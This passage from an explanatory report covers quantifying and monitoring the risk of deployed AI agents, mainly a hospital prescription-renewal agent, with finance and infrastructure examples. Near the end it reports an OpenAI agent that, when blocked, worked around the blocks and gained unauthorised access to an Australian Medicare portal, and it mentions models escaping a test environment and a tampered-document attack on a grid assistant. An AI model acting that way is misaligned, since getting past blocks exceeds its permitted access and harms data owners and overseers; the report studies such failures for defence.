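The researchers then combined six different models. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models had formed bubbles in markets of their own. Some models behaved differently depending on which others were present. By itself, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60. Among five agents that tended to form bubbles, it began to predict what they would do, earned more than they did, and made the price swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also started following the trend but reduced the swings. A bank that tests its agent alone could therefore misjudge how it will affect a market.

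All these results come from simple artificial markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

### The Bank of England's scenarios

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee in April that financial firms did not appear to have adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). But she said the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise says that trading firms use more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks.

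The July report is much more worried about cyberattacks and the rush to prevent them. It considers three scenarios:

- Defenders use AI well enough to stay ahead of attackers. Firms have to install security fixes constantly, some of which cause outages, and come to depend on a few AI companies for their defence.
- Large financial firms defend themselves well, but an attack or emergency shutdown at a smaller shared supplier, or in telecoms or energy, disrupts many of them at once.
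- Attackers gain powerful AI quickly and firms adapt too slowly. Unfixed weaknesses pile up, and a cyberattack could disrupt payments, trading and settlement across the system.

A bank can use the scenarios to find weak points, for example by asking which of its services would stop if a telecom company shut down for two days. The scenarios are indicative, so the bank can't use them as estimates of likelihood.

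Even in the best scenario, the volume of fixes is a danger. The Bank of England notes that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. If a bank installs 1,000 fixes a year and one in 10,000 causes an outage, it can expect one outage every ten years. With 20 times as many fixes, it can expect two a year, and more if staff have less time to test each one.

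The Bank of England is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It has run financial market stress exercises in several rounds, so that firms can respond to each other's actions. These exercises can reveal conflicts that separate tests would miss, such as ten funds all planning to raise cash by selling the same bonds.

Simulations may eventually show how AI agents would behave in such an exercise. The Bank for International Settlements launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare language models with rule-based programs as managers of simulated investments to learn what makes their decisions more or less alike.

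### Breeden's proposals

In a speech on 30 June, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that authorities should treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than before, improve their stress tests for it, and strengthen their plans for responding together with industry. Breeden also raised larger changes, mostly as questions:

- Should one bank be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022?
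- Should key firms have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing?
- Do markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse?

Breeden also suggested that regulators' existing rules may not be enough, since a person is unlikely to check everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift for the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

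The proposed backups would help only if they don't share the original fault. A bank can't take over a rival's payments, for example, if both depend on the cloud region that failed. A drawback of a market-wide trading halt is that it would also prevent careful investors from reducing their risks. Regulators would need to decide in advance who could order a halt and on what evidence.

### Evidence on cascades between sectors

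Thapa and colleagues identify ways AI could spread a failure in infrastructure beyond finance, including shared models, automated decisions and links between office computers and industrial equipment. In their main hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with a document used by an AI assistant that helps a power company diagnose faults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching operation, and a hurried engineer accepts it. The change puts stress on neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the false information and delays the recovery.

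The example is plausible, and the CrowdStrike failure shows that disruption can spread from emergency call centres to hospitals. But the review is a qualitative synthesis that looks for recurring mechanisms, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how often such cascades happen. Thapa and colleagues also find that AI security research often assumes researchers can inspect models and test systems offline. Infrastructure operators have to keep their services running and often can't inspect the models they buy.

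### Who can assess the whole network

No single organisation has all the information needed to predict how a failure would spread. A cloud company knows who its customers are, but not which of them could switch to paper for a day. A bank knows its own fallback plans but not its competitors'. Financial regulators can find out from banks which cloud companies they use and what their fallback plans are, but have less power over technology companies and none over hospitals.

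As a partial remedy, the UK government can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. Financial regulators can then oversee the services the company provides to the sector. Breeden's letter said the government had not designated any company by 1 April 2026. The parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

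To assess the combined risk, a supervisor would need several kinds of data.

| Data | What a supervisor could learn |
|---|---|
| Each vital service's model, version, cloud region and backup supplier | How many operators one outage would stop |
| How long each operator took to restore service in its last drill | Whether services would return before reserves run out |
| Which trades an agent chose, and which model it used | Whether agents at different firms are buying or selling the same assets |
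| Different firms' agents' answers to the same test cases | How similarly the agents might act in a crisis |

The last item is a version of the audit that Ross and colleagues recommend, which would measure how closely many agents' behaviour is correlated as well as how well each performs. Firms could send their answers to the regulator without revealing their strategies to competitors. Standard measures of herding exist for live trading, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applies them to AI agents. Regulators can't apply them to agents unless trading records identify which orders came from agents.

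Collecting data on which AI models and suppliers institutions use creates a security risk, because an attacker could use the data to find the suppliers whose failure would stop the most services. The data would also go out of date as developers release new models, so an annual survey could miss a change that affects every firm. Operators could instead report each change of model or supplier for their most important services as it happens. To cover hospitals, power and water as well, a government would have to combine reports from several regulators, which would need to record suppliers and model versions in the same way.

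## Combining the estimates into a decision to deploy

The hospital's leaders now have estimates of how often the agent will fail, how much harm would follow and how far an error could spread. To decide whether to deploy it, they have to combine these into a risk they can compare with the amount they are willing to accept. The usual tool is a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists a quick view of the most significant issues as one of the advantages of using a matrix.

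### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these grids and found that they can put risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate the proof with a grid of four cells. Suppose an assessor scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 high. A hazard with one high score gets a medium rating, and a hazard with none gets a low rating. Suppose also that severe hazards are rarer, so that:

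frequency = 0.75 − severity

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Rare and severe | 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The hazard rated low has four times the risk of the other two. With this formula, every hazard rated medium has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low, so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random. The assumption that severe hazards are rarer is realistic, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst harms.

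Vatanpour and colleagues tested the idea on Canadian data about 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix still ranked the infections correctly. It misranked hazards only after the researchers added invented ones that fitted the trend in the data. Even with the real data, though, the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

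In *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023), who also promotes risk-assessment software, defends matrices. Talbot argues that critics test badly designed matrices in isolation, while competent assessors combine matrices with data and decide how to spend money in a later step. Talbot also notes that organisations rarely use a grid of only four cells, and that Cox advised using matrices cautiously rather than abandoning them. These are fair points, but Talbot's evidence that matrices work is mainly that many successful organisations use them, and unsuccessful organisations may use them just as much. An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports a search that found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems and would replace matrices with fully quantitative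 methods.

The most serious limitation of a matrix for a decision to deploy is that nobody can add up its ratings. If the hospital has 30 failures rated low, the matrix doesn't show whether their total risk is acceptable. A matrix can help staff choose which failures to discuss first, but the leaders need to calculate the total risk.

### Trees and layers of protection

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the main quantitative methods to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Its analysts split a catastrophic accident into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates.

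An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. The hospital's tree starts with a serious error by the agent. Its 3,000 clean test cases gave an upper bound of two such errors a day, or 730 a year. At the first branch, the pharmacist either catches the error or misses it. At the second, the patient either comes to harm or doesn't. If the pharmacist misses 10% of the errors, and 5% of those injure someone, the result is:

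730 × 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 3.7 injuries a year

| Outcome per year (illustrative) | Pharmacist misses 10% | Pharmacist misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist catches the error | 657 | 438 |
| Patient gets the wrong drug but no injury | 69.4 | 277.4 |
| Patient is injured | 3.7 | 14.6 |

The earlier calculation, with half as many errors and twice the miss rate, also gave 3.7. Here, 3.7 is an upper estimate only with respect to the agent's error rate. The other two fractions are assumptions, and if the pharmacist misses 40% of the errors, the expected number of injuries quadruples.

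A fault tree works backwards from a harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. When two failures must both happen, the team joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities if the failures are independent. When either failure is enough, the team uses an OR gate and adds the probabilities, which is a close approximation when both are small.

In the hospital's fault tree, an unsafe drug reaches a patient only if the agent makes an error and the pharmacist misses it, but an outdated allergy list can cause both failures. Suppose outdated allergy lists cause a tenth of the agent's serious errors, and the pharmacist misses all of these and 10% of the rest. The pharmacist then misses 19% of serious errors overall (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the expected injuries rise from 3.7 to 6.9 a year.

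Chemical plants often use a simpler method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA). The team multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each protective layer fails, then compares the result with a target. The arithmetic is the same as in the event tree, but LOPA has strict rules about which safeguards count. Bridges (2010) explains in *LOPA and Human Reliability* that a layer must be independent of the original failure and of the other layers, able to stop the accident, kept in working order, and proven to be as reliable as the team claims. Some companies give no credit to any layer that depends on a person. If the hospital did the same, its estimate would rise to 36.5 injuries a year.

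### How much credit human review deserves

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is sceptical of human checks. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives three situations in which HSE would refuse them credit: the person relies on the same sensor and alarm as the control system, operates the same final device as another layer, or has other demands on their time. The pharmacist reads the same patient record as the agent and has 14 seconds for each renewal, so an inspector applying these rules to the hospital would probably give the pharmacist's review no credit.

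Even where a regulator allows some credit, it may be small. The international standard that Chambers describes limits the credit for a plant's basic control system, including its operators' routine actions, to less than a tenfold reduction in risk. A 10% miss rate gives exactly a tenfold reduction, so even the hospital's optimistic case would be just over the limit.

Bridges, a consultant, expects people to fail about 5% of the time when they respond to an alarm under the best conditions. These include clear procedures, drills at least once a year and a response that takes less than half the time available. Bridges estimates that a badly managed workload can raise error rates up to tenfold. An eightfold increase would raise 5% to the hospital's pessimistic figure of 40%. Bridges's figures come from chemical plants, where operators respond to alarms, but the pharmacist gets no alarm and has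 to find about one serious error among 1,000 renewals.

Medical studies offer closer evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

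| Radiologists' experience | Usual share of correct ratings | Share correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The hospital can't simply use these percentages, because the AI was simulated and rating a mammogram differs from checking a prescription. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than the hospital's agent should be. That could make the experiment's results too pessimistic, or too optimistic if people trust a reliable system more and check it less.

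*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check. Showing the AI's reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume its pharmacist will catch more errors if the agent explains each renewal.

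*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, which is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison didn't measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

Reviewers can also fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error. If the hospital's agent never renews a patient's heart drug, the pharmacist has nothing in the queue to approve or reject. The pharmacist's review, however careful, should therefore not lower the estimated risk of that failure.

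These studies all concern health care, and reviewers in a bank or benefits office may do better or worse. Each operator should therefore rely on its own planted-error test. If the hospital plants 100 errors and the pharmacist misses ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. That gives between 1.8 and 6.4 injuries a year, before allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates.

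The fuel industry reduced its reliance on people after a tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005 and caused a huge explosion. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* describes the official recommendation that a highly reliable system should prevent overfilling. Operators had both controlled the filling and guarded against mistakes. Chambers says sites then added an electromechanical layer as the last defence. Similarly, the hospital could have the pharmacy queue itself enforce the rule about old allergy records.

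### The average of the worst years

The event tree gives an average number of injuries, which is a poor measure of the risk of a rare disaster. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. It distinguishes the hospital's small errors, which cost about $36,500 every year, from the 1-in-200 chance of a $7.3 million update failure, even though both have the same average annual loss.

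| Measure | Illustrative loss |
|---|---|
| Average over all years | $73,000 |
| 99th percentile | $36,500 |
| CVaR, the average of the worst 1% of years | $3.7 million |

In 200 typical years, the worst 1% consists of two years. One includes the faulty update and costs about $7.34 million, and the other costs $36,500. Their average cost is about $3.7 million. The 99th percentile does not reflect the cost of the update because the update happens less than once in 100 years.

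The accuracy of CVaR depends on the estimated probability of the rare event. The hospital's three experts put the yearly chance of a faulty update at 1 in 50, 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. The first estimate gives a CVaR of $7.3 million, and the last gives about $770,000. The hospital should show its leaders the whole range and calculate CVaR for injuries as well as money.

### From failure paths to a risk score

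Event trees need probabilities for each branch, and with agents the branches can run through many kinds of software and equipment. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a standard way to describe such a path and turn it into a score. An assessor traces the failure through up to seven layers: physical equipment, sensors, data, computing, actions, the outside environment and timing. The score for that path is:

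residual risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

Reachability is how exposed the path is, exploitability is how feasible the attack or failure is, and amplification is how far the harm broadens along the way. K measures the strength of the controls:

K = chance of catastrophe with baseline controls / chance with the proposed controls

K is calculated from a model in which the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. Better detection or containment makes the system less likely to reach the catastrophic state within a set time. At the hospital, 5% of the agent's serious errors would injure someone without a pharmacist. A pharmacist who misses 10% of those errors reduces the figure to 0.5%, so K is 10. If the pharmacist misses 40%, the figure is 2% and K falls to 2.5.

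In the banking case, an agent that processes loan documents receives a corrupted record, which distorts its decision. A review is delayed at the same time, and the error affects what happens to the customer. In the warehouse case, corrupted sensor data delays a robot's decision until it can't stop in time.

| Case | K | Chance of catastrophe with the controls | Implied chance at baseline | Risk score |
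|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank agent | 1.339 | 22% | 30% | 966,412 |
| Warehouse robot | 1.527 | 51% | 77% | 2,563,283 |

The scores are calculated from inputs that experts assigned, and they don't measure dollars or injuries. Karim and colleagues say to use them only for comparison. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations of each case, and the average scores came within 2% of those in the table. But the simulations used the same model of failure as the formula, so the agreement is no evidence that either would predict failures in a real bank or warehouse. The formula also treats the factors in the numerator as independent.

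Both cases cover only 0.75 seconds. That suits a robot that has to stop before a collision, but a loan review can take hours or days. The framework penalizes time spent in a faulty state that nobody can observe. This penalty should matter a great deal for a bank, but it is negligible over 0.75 seconds. The researchers describe CVaR as an existing way to report extreme losses, but they report only averages and 95th percentiles for their own cases. An operator could use the framework to compare controls. In the banking case, for example, weakening detection raised the score more than weakening response or recovery did. But the operator can't yet use the score to decide whether an agent is safe enough to deploy.

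### The safety case and what would defeat it

A calculation must be supported by an argument that its inputs apply to the service in question, which a safety case provides. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this agent is safe enough to renew existing prescriptions for adults at this hospital, with a pharmacist reviewing each one", and breaks that claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or produce probabilities, and suggest including the results of risk models in a safety case's evidence.

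A reviewer should try to defeat each claim. The hospital's case might include these:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes at most two serious errors a day | 3,000 clean test cases | Real patients are more complicated than the test cases, or the model has changed |
| The pharmacist catches 90% of them | A test with planted errors | The planted errors were easier to spot than real ones |
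| At most 5% of missed errors injure someone | Records of past medication errors | The agent handles more dangerous drugs than those in the records |
| Staff can take over if the agent stops | A drill with 12 people | Neighbouring hospitals need the same agency staff |

The main claim fails if any claim it depends on fails. Suppose the reviewer learns that the pharmacist had two minutes for each renewal during the planted-error test but has only 14 seconds in normal work. The test is then weak evidence of how well the pharmacist catches errors at normal speed, so the hospital has to repeat it at that speed or claim less for the pharmacist's review. Writing down in advance what would defeat each claim makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

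### Accepting the risk, or changing the deployment

The hospital's board should set its risk appetite before it sees the estimates, or it may be tempted to choose a limit that the agent happens to meet. It could reasonably start from the service's record without the agent. If pharmacists working alone caused about four injuries a year, for example, the board might require the agent to do no worse. The board also needs a limit for disasters, such as no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that injures ten or more patients.

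A named executive with the authority to stop the agent should then accept the residual risk in writing, on the advice of the clinical safety officer. The team that built the service shouldn't decide, because it has an interest in the launch. If the risk exceeds the hospital's risk appetite, the decision should go back to the board. The supplier can share the cost through a contract, but it can't accept a risk on behalf of the hospital's patients.

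With 36.5 expected injuries before review, the agent meets the limit of four only if the pharmacist misses less than about 11% of its serious errors. The plausible range for the miss rate from the planted-error test is 5% to 18%, so the test doesn't show whether the agent meets the limit. The board could refuse to deploy the agent until it has better evidence, or it could restrict what the agent does. In the earlier example, errors with blood thinners caused 82% of the injuries. If every request for a blood thinner goes to a doctor, the estimates change as follows.

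| Pharmacist misses | Injuries a year, all drugs | Injuries a year, no blood thinners |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| Everything | 36.5 | 6.6 |

Injuries from the restricted agent stay below four even if the pharmacist misses 40% of its errors. The restriction takes up doctors' time, but it makes the decision depend much less on an uncertain estimate of how many errors the pharmacist misses.

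The hospital could also introduce the agent in stages, as the Utah pilots did. With 100 renewals a day instead of 2,000, the pessimistic estimate of 14.6 injuries a year would fall to about 0.7. But the pharmacist would have nearly five minutes for each renewal and would probably catch more errors than at full volume. To make the first stage a realistic test, the hospital should limit the time per renewal to what the pharmacist would have at full volume, for example by assigning other work. A second person should check every case to protect patients.

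Insurance can pay for a loss but doesn't prevent the injury, so the hospital should leave its estimate of injuries unchanged even with full cover. For the faulty update, the expected payout is $36,500 a year, and an insurer would charge more than that to cover its costs and uncertainty. The premium could be much higher if the insurer covers many hospitals with the same model supplier, because one update could produce claims from all of them.

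### Whether the numbers help

Experts disagree about whether estimates like these are good enough to guide decisions. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance for a workshop on catastrophic misuse and loss of control of the most advanced AI. Data on these risks are much scarcer than data on prescription errors, but an operator faces many of the same problems.

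Numerical risk estimates are useful because people can compare and challenge them. An operator that rates a risk only as "medium" can't set a measurable limit or work out how much risk a safeguard removes. Building a model also makes a team state its assumptions. The hospital might never have asked how many errors its pharmacist misses if it hadn't needed that number for the event tree.

Sceptics at the workshop worried that detailed models could create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor. More detail requires more assumptions about how the parts are related. A model with five uncertain inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat the inputs as independent. They also cover only the scenarios somebody thought of, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound on the risk than a best estimate. Nobody can check predictions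 of catastrophes against outcomes if none has happened.

Drawing on industrial safety, Chambers objects more practically that engineers who concentrate on estimating human error may neglect ways to prevent it. The hospital could spend months finding out whether its pharmacist misses 10% or 12% of errors when a simple rule about old allergy records would prevent some of them.

Workshop participants suggested building several models with different assumptions and matching the standard of evidence to the decision. The same safeguard may help most in every model, even if the models give different estimates of the risk's size. Deciding whether a risk is below a limit is harder than choosing a safeguard, and may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds.

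The hospital's estimates fit this pattern. They range from 3.7 to 36.5 injuries a year, depending on how many errors the pharmacist is assumed to catch, but in every case sending blood thinners to a doctor prevents 82% of them. That is a good reason to adopt the restriction now. The numbers are too uncertain to justify deploying the unrestricted agent, because it meets the board's limit only under the most favourable assumption about the pharmacist. Even for the restricted agent, the total covers only the failures in the tree, so the board has to judge the faulty update separately. The experts' middle estimate for the chance of an update injuring ten or more patients is 1 in 200 a year, which is five times the board's limit for disasters. The hospital should deploy the agent only if it has an automatic stop that keeps the number of injuries below ten.

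## Reassessing the risk after deployment

The hospital's board approved one version of a model, with particular instructions, tools and permissions, and with a pharmacist who has 14 seconds for each renewal. The risk estimates apply only to that arrangement, and parts of it may change within weeks, sometimes because of decisions made outside the hospital. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which changes will reopen the assessment, and use records from the deployed system to check whether the estimates were right.

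### Changes that reopen an assessment

Most changes affect only some of the estimates, so the hospital can repeat part of the work.

| Change | Estimate that may no longer hold | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or staff edit its instructions | How often the agent makes errors | The test cases |
| The agent gains a tool or a permission | Which failures are possible, and how much harm they do | The hazard analysis, starting with the new action |
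| The pharmacist gets less time | How many errors the review catches | The planted-error test |
| The hospital opens a kidney clinic | How often errors happen and how often they injure someone | The mix of test cases and the injury estimate |
| Another agent starts using the same records | How far an error can spread | The dependency map and fault injection |

Some events suggest that a risk estimate was wrong from the start, such as an injury, a near miss that matches no listed failure mode, or a serious incident at another organisation with similar agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search prompted by an incident at another organisation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began checking its own records two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

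An approval should also have an end date, such as one year, so that the hospital eventually catches changes that nobody reported.

### Releasing the agent in stages

In a staged release, an agent gains authority only when the evidence from the previous stage supports it. The hospital's plan might look like this, with illustrative thresholds. Requests for blood thinners go to a doctor at every stage.

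| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Proposes renewals that never reach the queue | No serious errors in 3,000 checked cases | A serious error restarts the count |
| Recommendation | Writes renewals for a pharmacist to approve | The pharmacist catches at least 90% of planted errors at normal speed | The supplier replaces the model |
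| Limited action | Issues 100 renewals a day, which a pharmacist checks afterwards | No serious errors in 5,000 renewals | An injury, a new model or too many errors in a week |
| Wider authority | Issues up to 2,000 a day, with checks on a random sample | Continued results within the board's limits | The same, or a fall in the number of staff who can take over |

The figure of 5,000 comes from the board's limit of four injuries a year. Without blood thinners or any review, two serious errors a day would injure about 6.6 patients a year. To stay within the limit, the agent would have to make fewer than about 1.2 serious errors a day, or 0.06% of renewals. By the rule of three, it takes about 5,000 cases without a serious error to support the claim that the rate is below 0.06% (3/0.0006).

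At 100 renewals a day, 5,000 cases take 50 days. If the supplier replaces the model every month, the count restarts before reaching 5,000 and the agent never moves beyond limited action. The hospital could ask the supplier to keep one version available for the whole trial. It could also raise the limit to 200 renewals a day, which would halve the time to 25 days but double the number of patients exposed each day.

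Before launch, when staff do not yet depend on the time the agent saves, the hospital should write down the conditions for returning the agent from wider authority to only making recommendations. It also needs enough staff to make that return possible, because a pharmacist who has been checking only a sample of renewals could then have to review 2,000 a day.

### What to measure in live use

Five kinds of record can update the hospital's estimates:

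- Overrides are renewals that the pharmacist deletes or corrects. They are common enough to reveal a change in the agent's error rate quickly. A fall in overrides is ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the pharmacist may have become less careful.
- Reversed actions are renewals that someone cancels after approval. These errors got past the review, so they help the hospital estimate residual risk.
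- Near misses include wrong drugs that a patient notices before taking them. Comparing them with injuries helps the hospital estimate how often an uncorrected error does harm.
- Complaints can reveal harms that never appear in the queue, such as a heart drug that the agent failed to renew. They arrive late, and patients who don't notice an error won't complain.
- Drift is a change in the requests the agent receives. It can warn of trouble before any errors appear.

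Drift can increase serious errors even when the agent has not changed. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the agent makes serious errors in 0.05% of simple renewals and 2% of complicated ones. If the share of complicated patients rises from 10% to 20%, the expected number of serious errors rises from 4.9 to 8.8 a day. The hospital could notice the new mix within days and send some patients to a doctor.

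### Telling a real rise from chance

Suppose the pharmacist normally stops eight wrong renewals a day, and one Tuesday stops 14. If the errors are independent and the average has not changed, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of stopping exactly k:

chance of k = e⁻⁸ × 8ᵏ / k!

Adding the chances for 14 and every higher number gives 3.4%. An alarm set at 14 would therefore go off by chance about 12 times a year, so one day at 14 is not strong evidence of a fault.

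A weekly total is more informative. It normally averages 56, and the chance of 78 or more is about 0.3%, so an alarm set at 78 would go off falsely about once every six years. But it can miss a moderate rise.

| True average number stopped each day | Chance that a week's total reaches 78 |
|---|---|
| 8, no change | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 12 | 76% |

The alarm would probably detect a 50% rise within a week, but it has about a 44% chance of missing a 25% rise for four weeks in a row (the weekly chance of a miss, which rounds to 0.82, raised to the fourth power). The hospital could add a second alarm for a smaller rise that lasts a month. It shouldn't lower the weekly threshold instead, because staff who get frequent false alarms learn to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings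 about flawed training tasks, and the tasks then stayed in use longer than they should have.

The calculation assumes a steady number of requests. If requests double, the hospital should expect twice as many errors. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently, but one badly formatted batch of records could cause 14 errors in an afternoon. That would not mean the agent had become worse in general, though staff should still find the cause.

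The pharmacist's count includes only the errors the pharmacist notices. If the agent's errors rise from 10 to 16 a day and a tired pharmacist catches half of them, the count stays at eight while the number of wrong renewals reaching patients rises from two to eight. To detect this increase, the hospital has to keep planting known errors and checking a random sample of approved renewals.

Even a small number of injuries is strong evidence that the risk was underestimated. The hospital's optimistic estimate for the restricted agent was 0.7 injuries a year. If that is right, the chance of two or more in a given month is about 1 in 600. The hospital should still investigate after the first injury, because a single case can reveal a failure mode that nobody had listed.

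### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise some future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

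Jha's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that the plans cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that changes outside a plan still need FDA review. Suppose a supplier sells the hospital's agent as a medical device, with a plan that allows retraining on newer patient records as long as the new version makes at most as many serious errors as the old one on a fixed set of cases.

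| Later change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model, and it passes the test | Yes |
| The supplier retrains the model, and it fails the test | No |
| The supplier lets the agent change doses | No, because the plan doesn't include this change |
| The hospital halves the pharmacist's review time | No, because the device itself has not changed |

The last row matters most to an operator. A plan covers changes to the maker's product, so the hospital still has to reassess the risk when its staff, patients or other software change.

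It is unclear how well these plans would work for an agent built on a language model. The FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device by the time of the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, which covers events up to at least March 2026. A maker can only plan for changes it can foresee, and a company that builds its device on another developer's model may not know what the next version will change.

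In August 2026, the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices, whose subjects include monitoring after sale, general-purpose models and agentic systems (FDA, 2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that one part of the proposed risk scale measures how independently the software acts, from providing information to fully autonomous action. Such a scale would suit agents better than one based only on the patient's illness. But the FDA paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

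As noted earlier, the American bank regulators' model guidance and ISO's advice on machine learning also exclude generative AI.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

Two incidents in 2026 show how an assessment can fail. In both, a developer's own agents ran without the usual public safeguards, so neither incident can be used to estimate a failure rate for a bank or hospital.

In June, OpenAI gave an internal agent the apparently harmless job of researching public spending on medicine. When the agent was repeatedly blocked, it looked for ways around the blocks and gained unauthorised access to an Australian website for Medicare statistics. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual (*Press conference*, 2026).

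The failed assumption seems to have been that an agent with a harmless task would stop when a website blocked it. An assessor who scored only the task would probably have put this agent in the lowest risk tier. The agent's internet access and its response to obstacles indicated the risk better.

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, learned of it from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, using documents tabled in parliament.

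| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
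| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to notify the agency after recording the incident. The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. An operator can shorten the second delay by giving its suppliers a contact who is always on duty and sending a test message to see how long a reply takes.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government had designed and tested its response processes for malicious attacks, not for a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

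The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The review recommends considering mandatory, time-limited reports of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not create a reporting duty or set a start date.

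### Claude models in security tests

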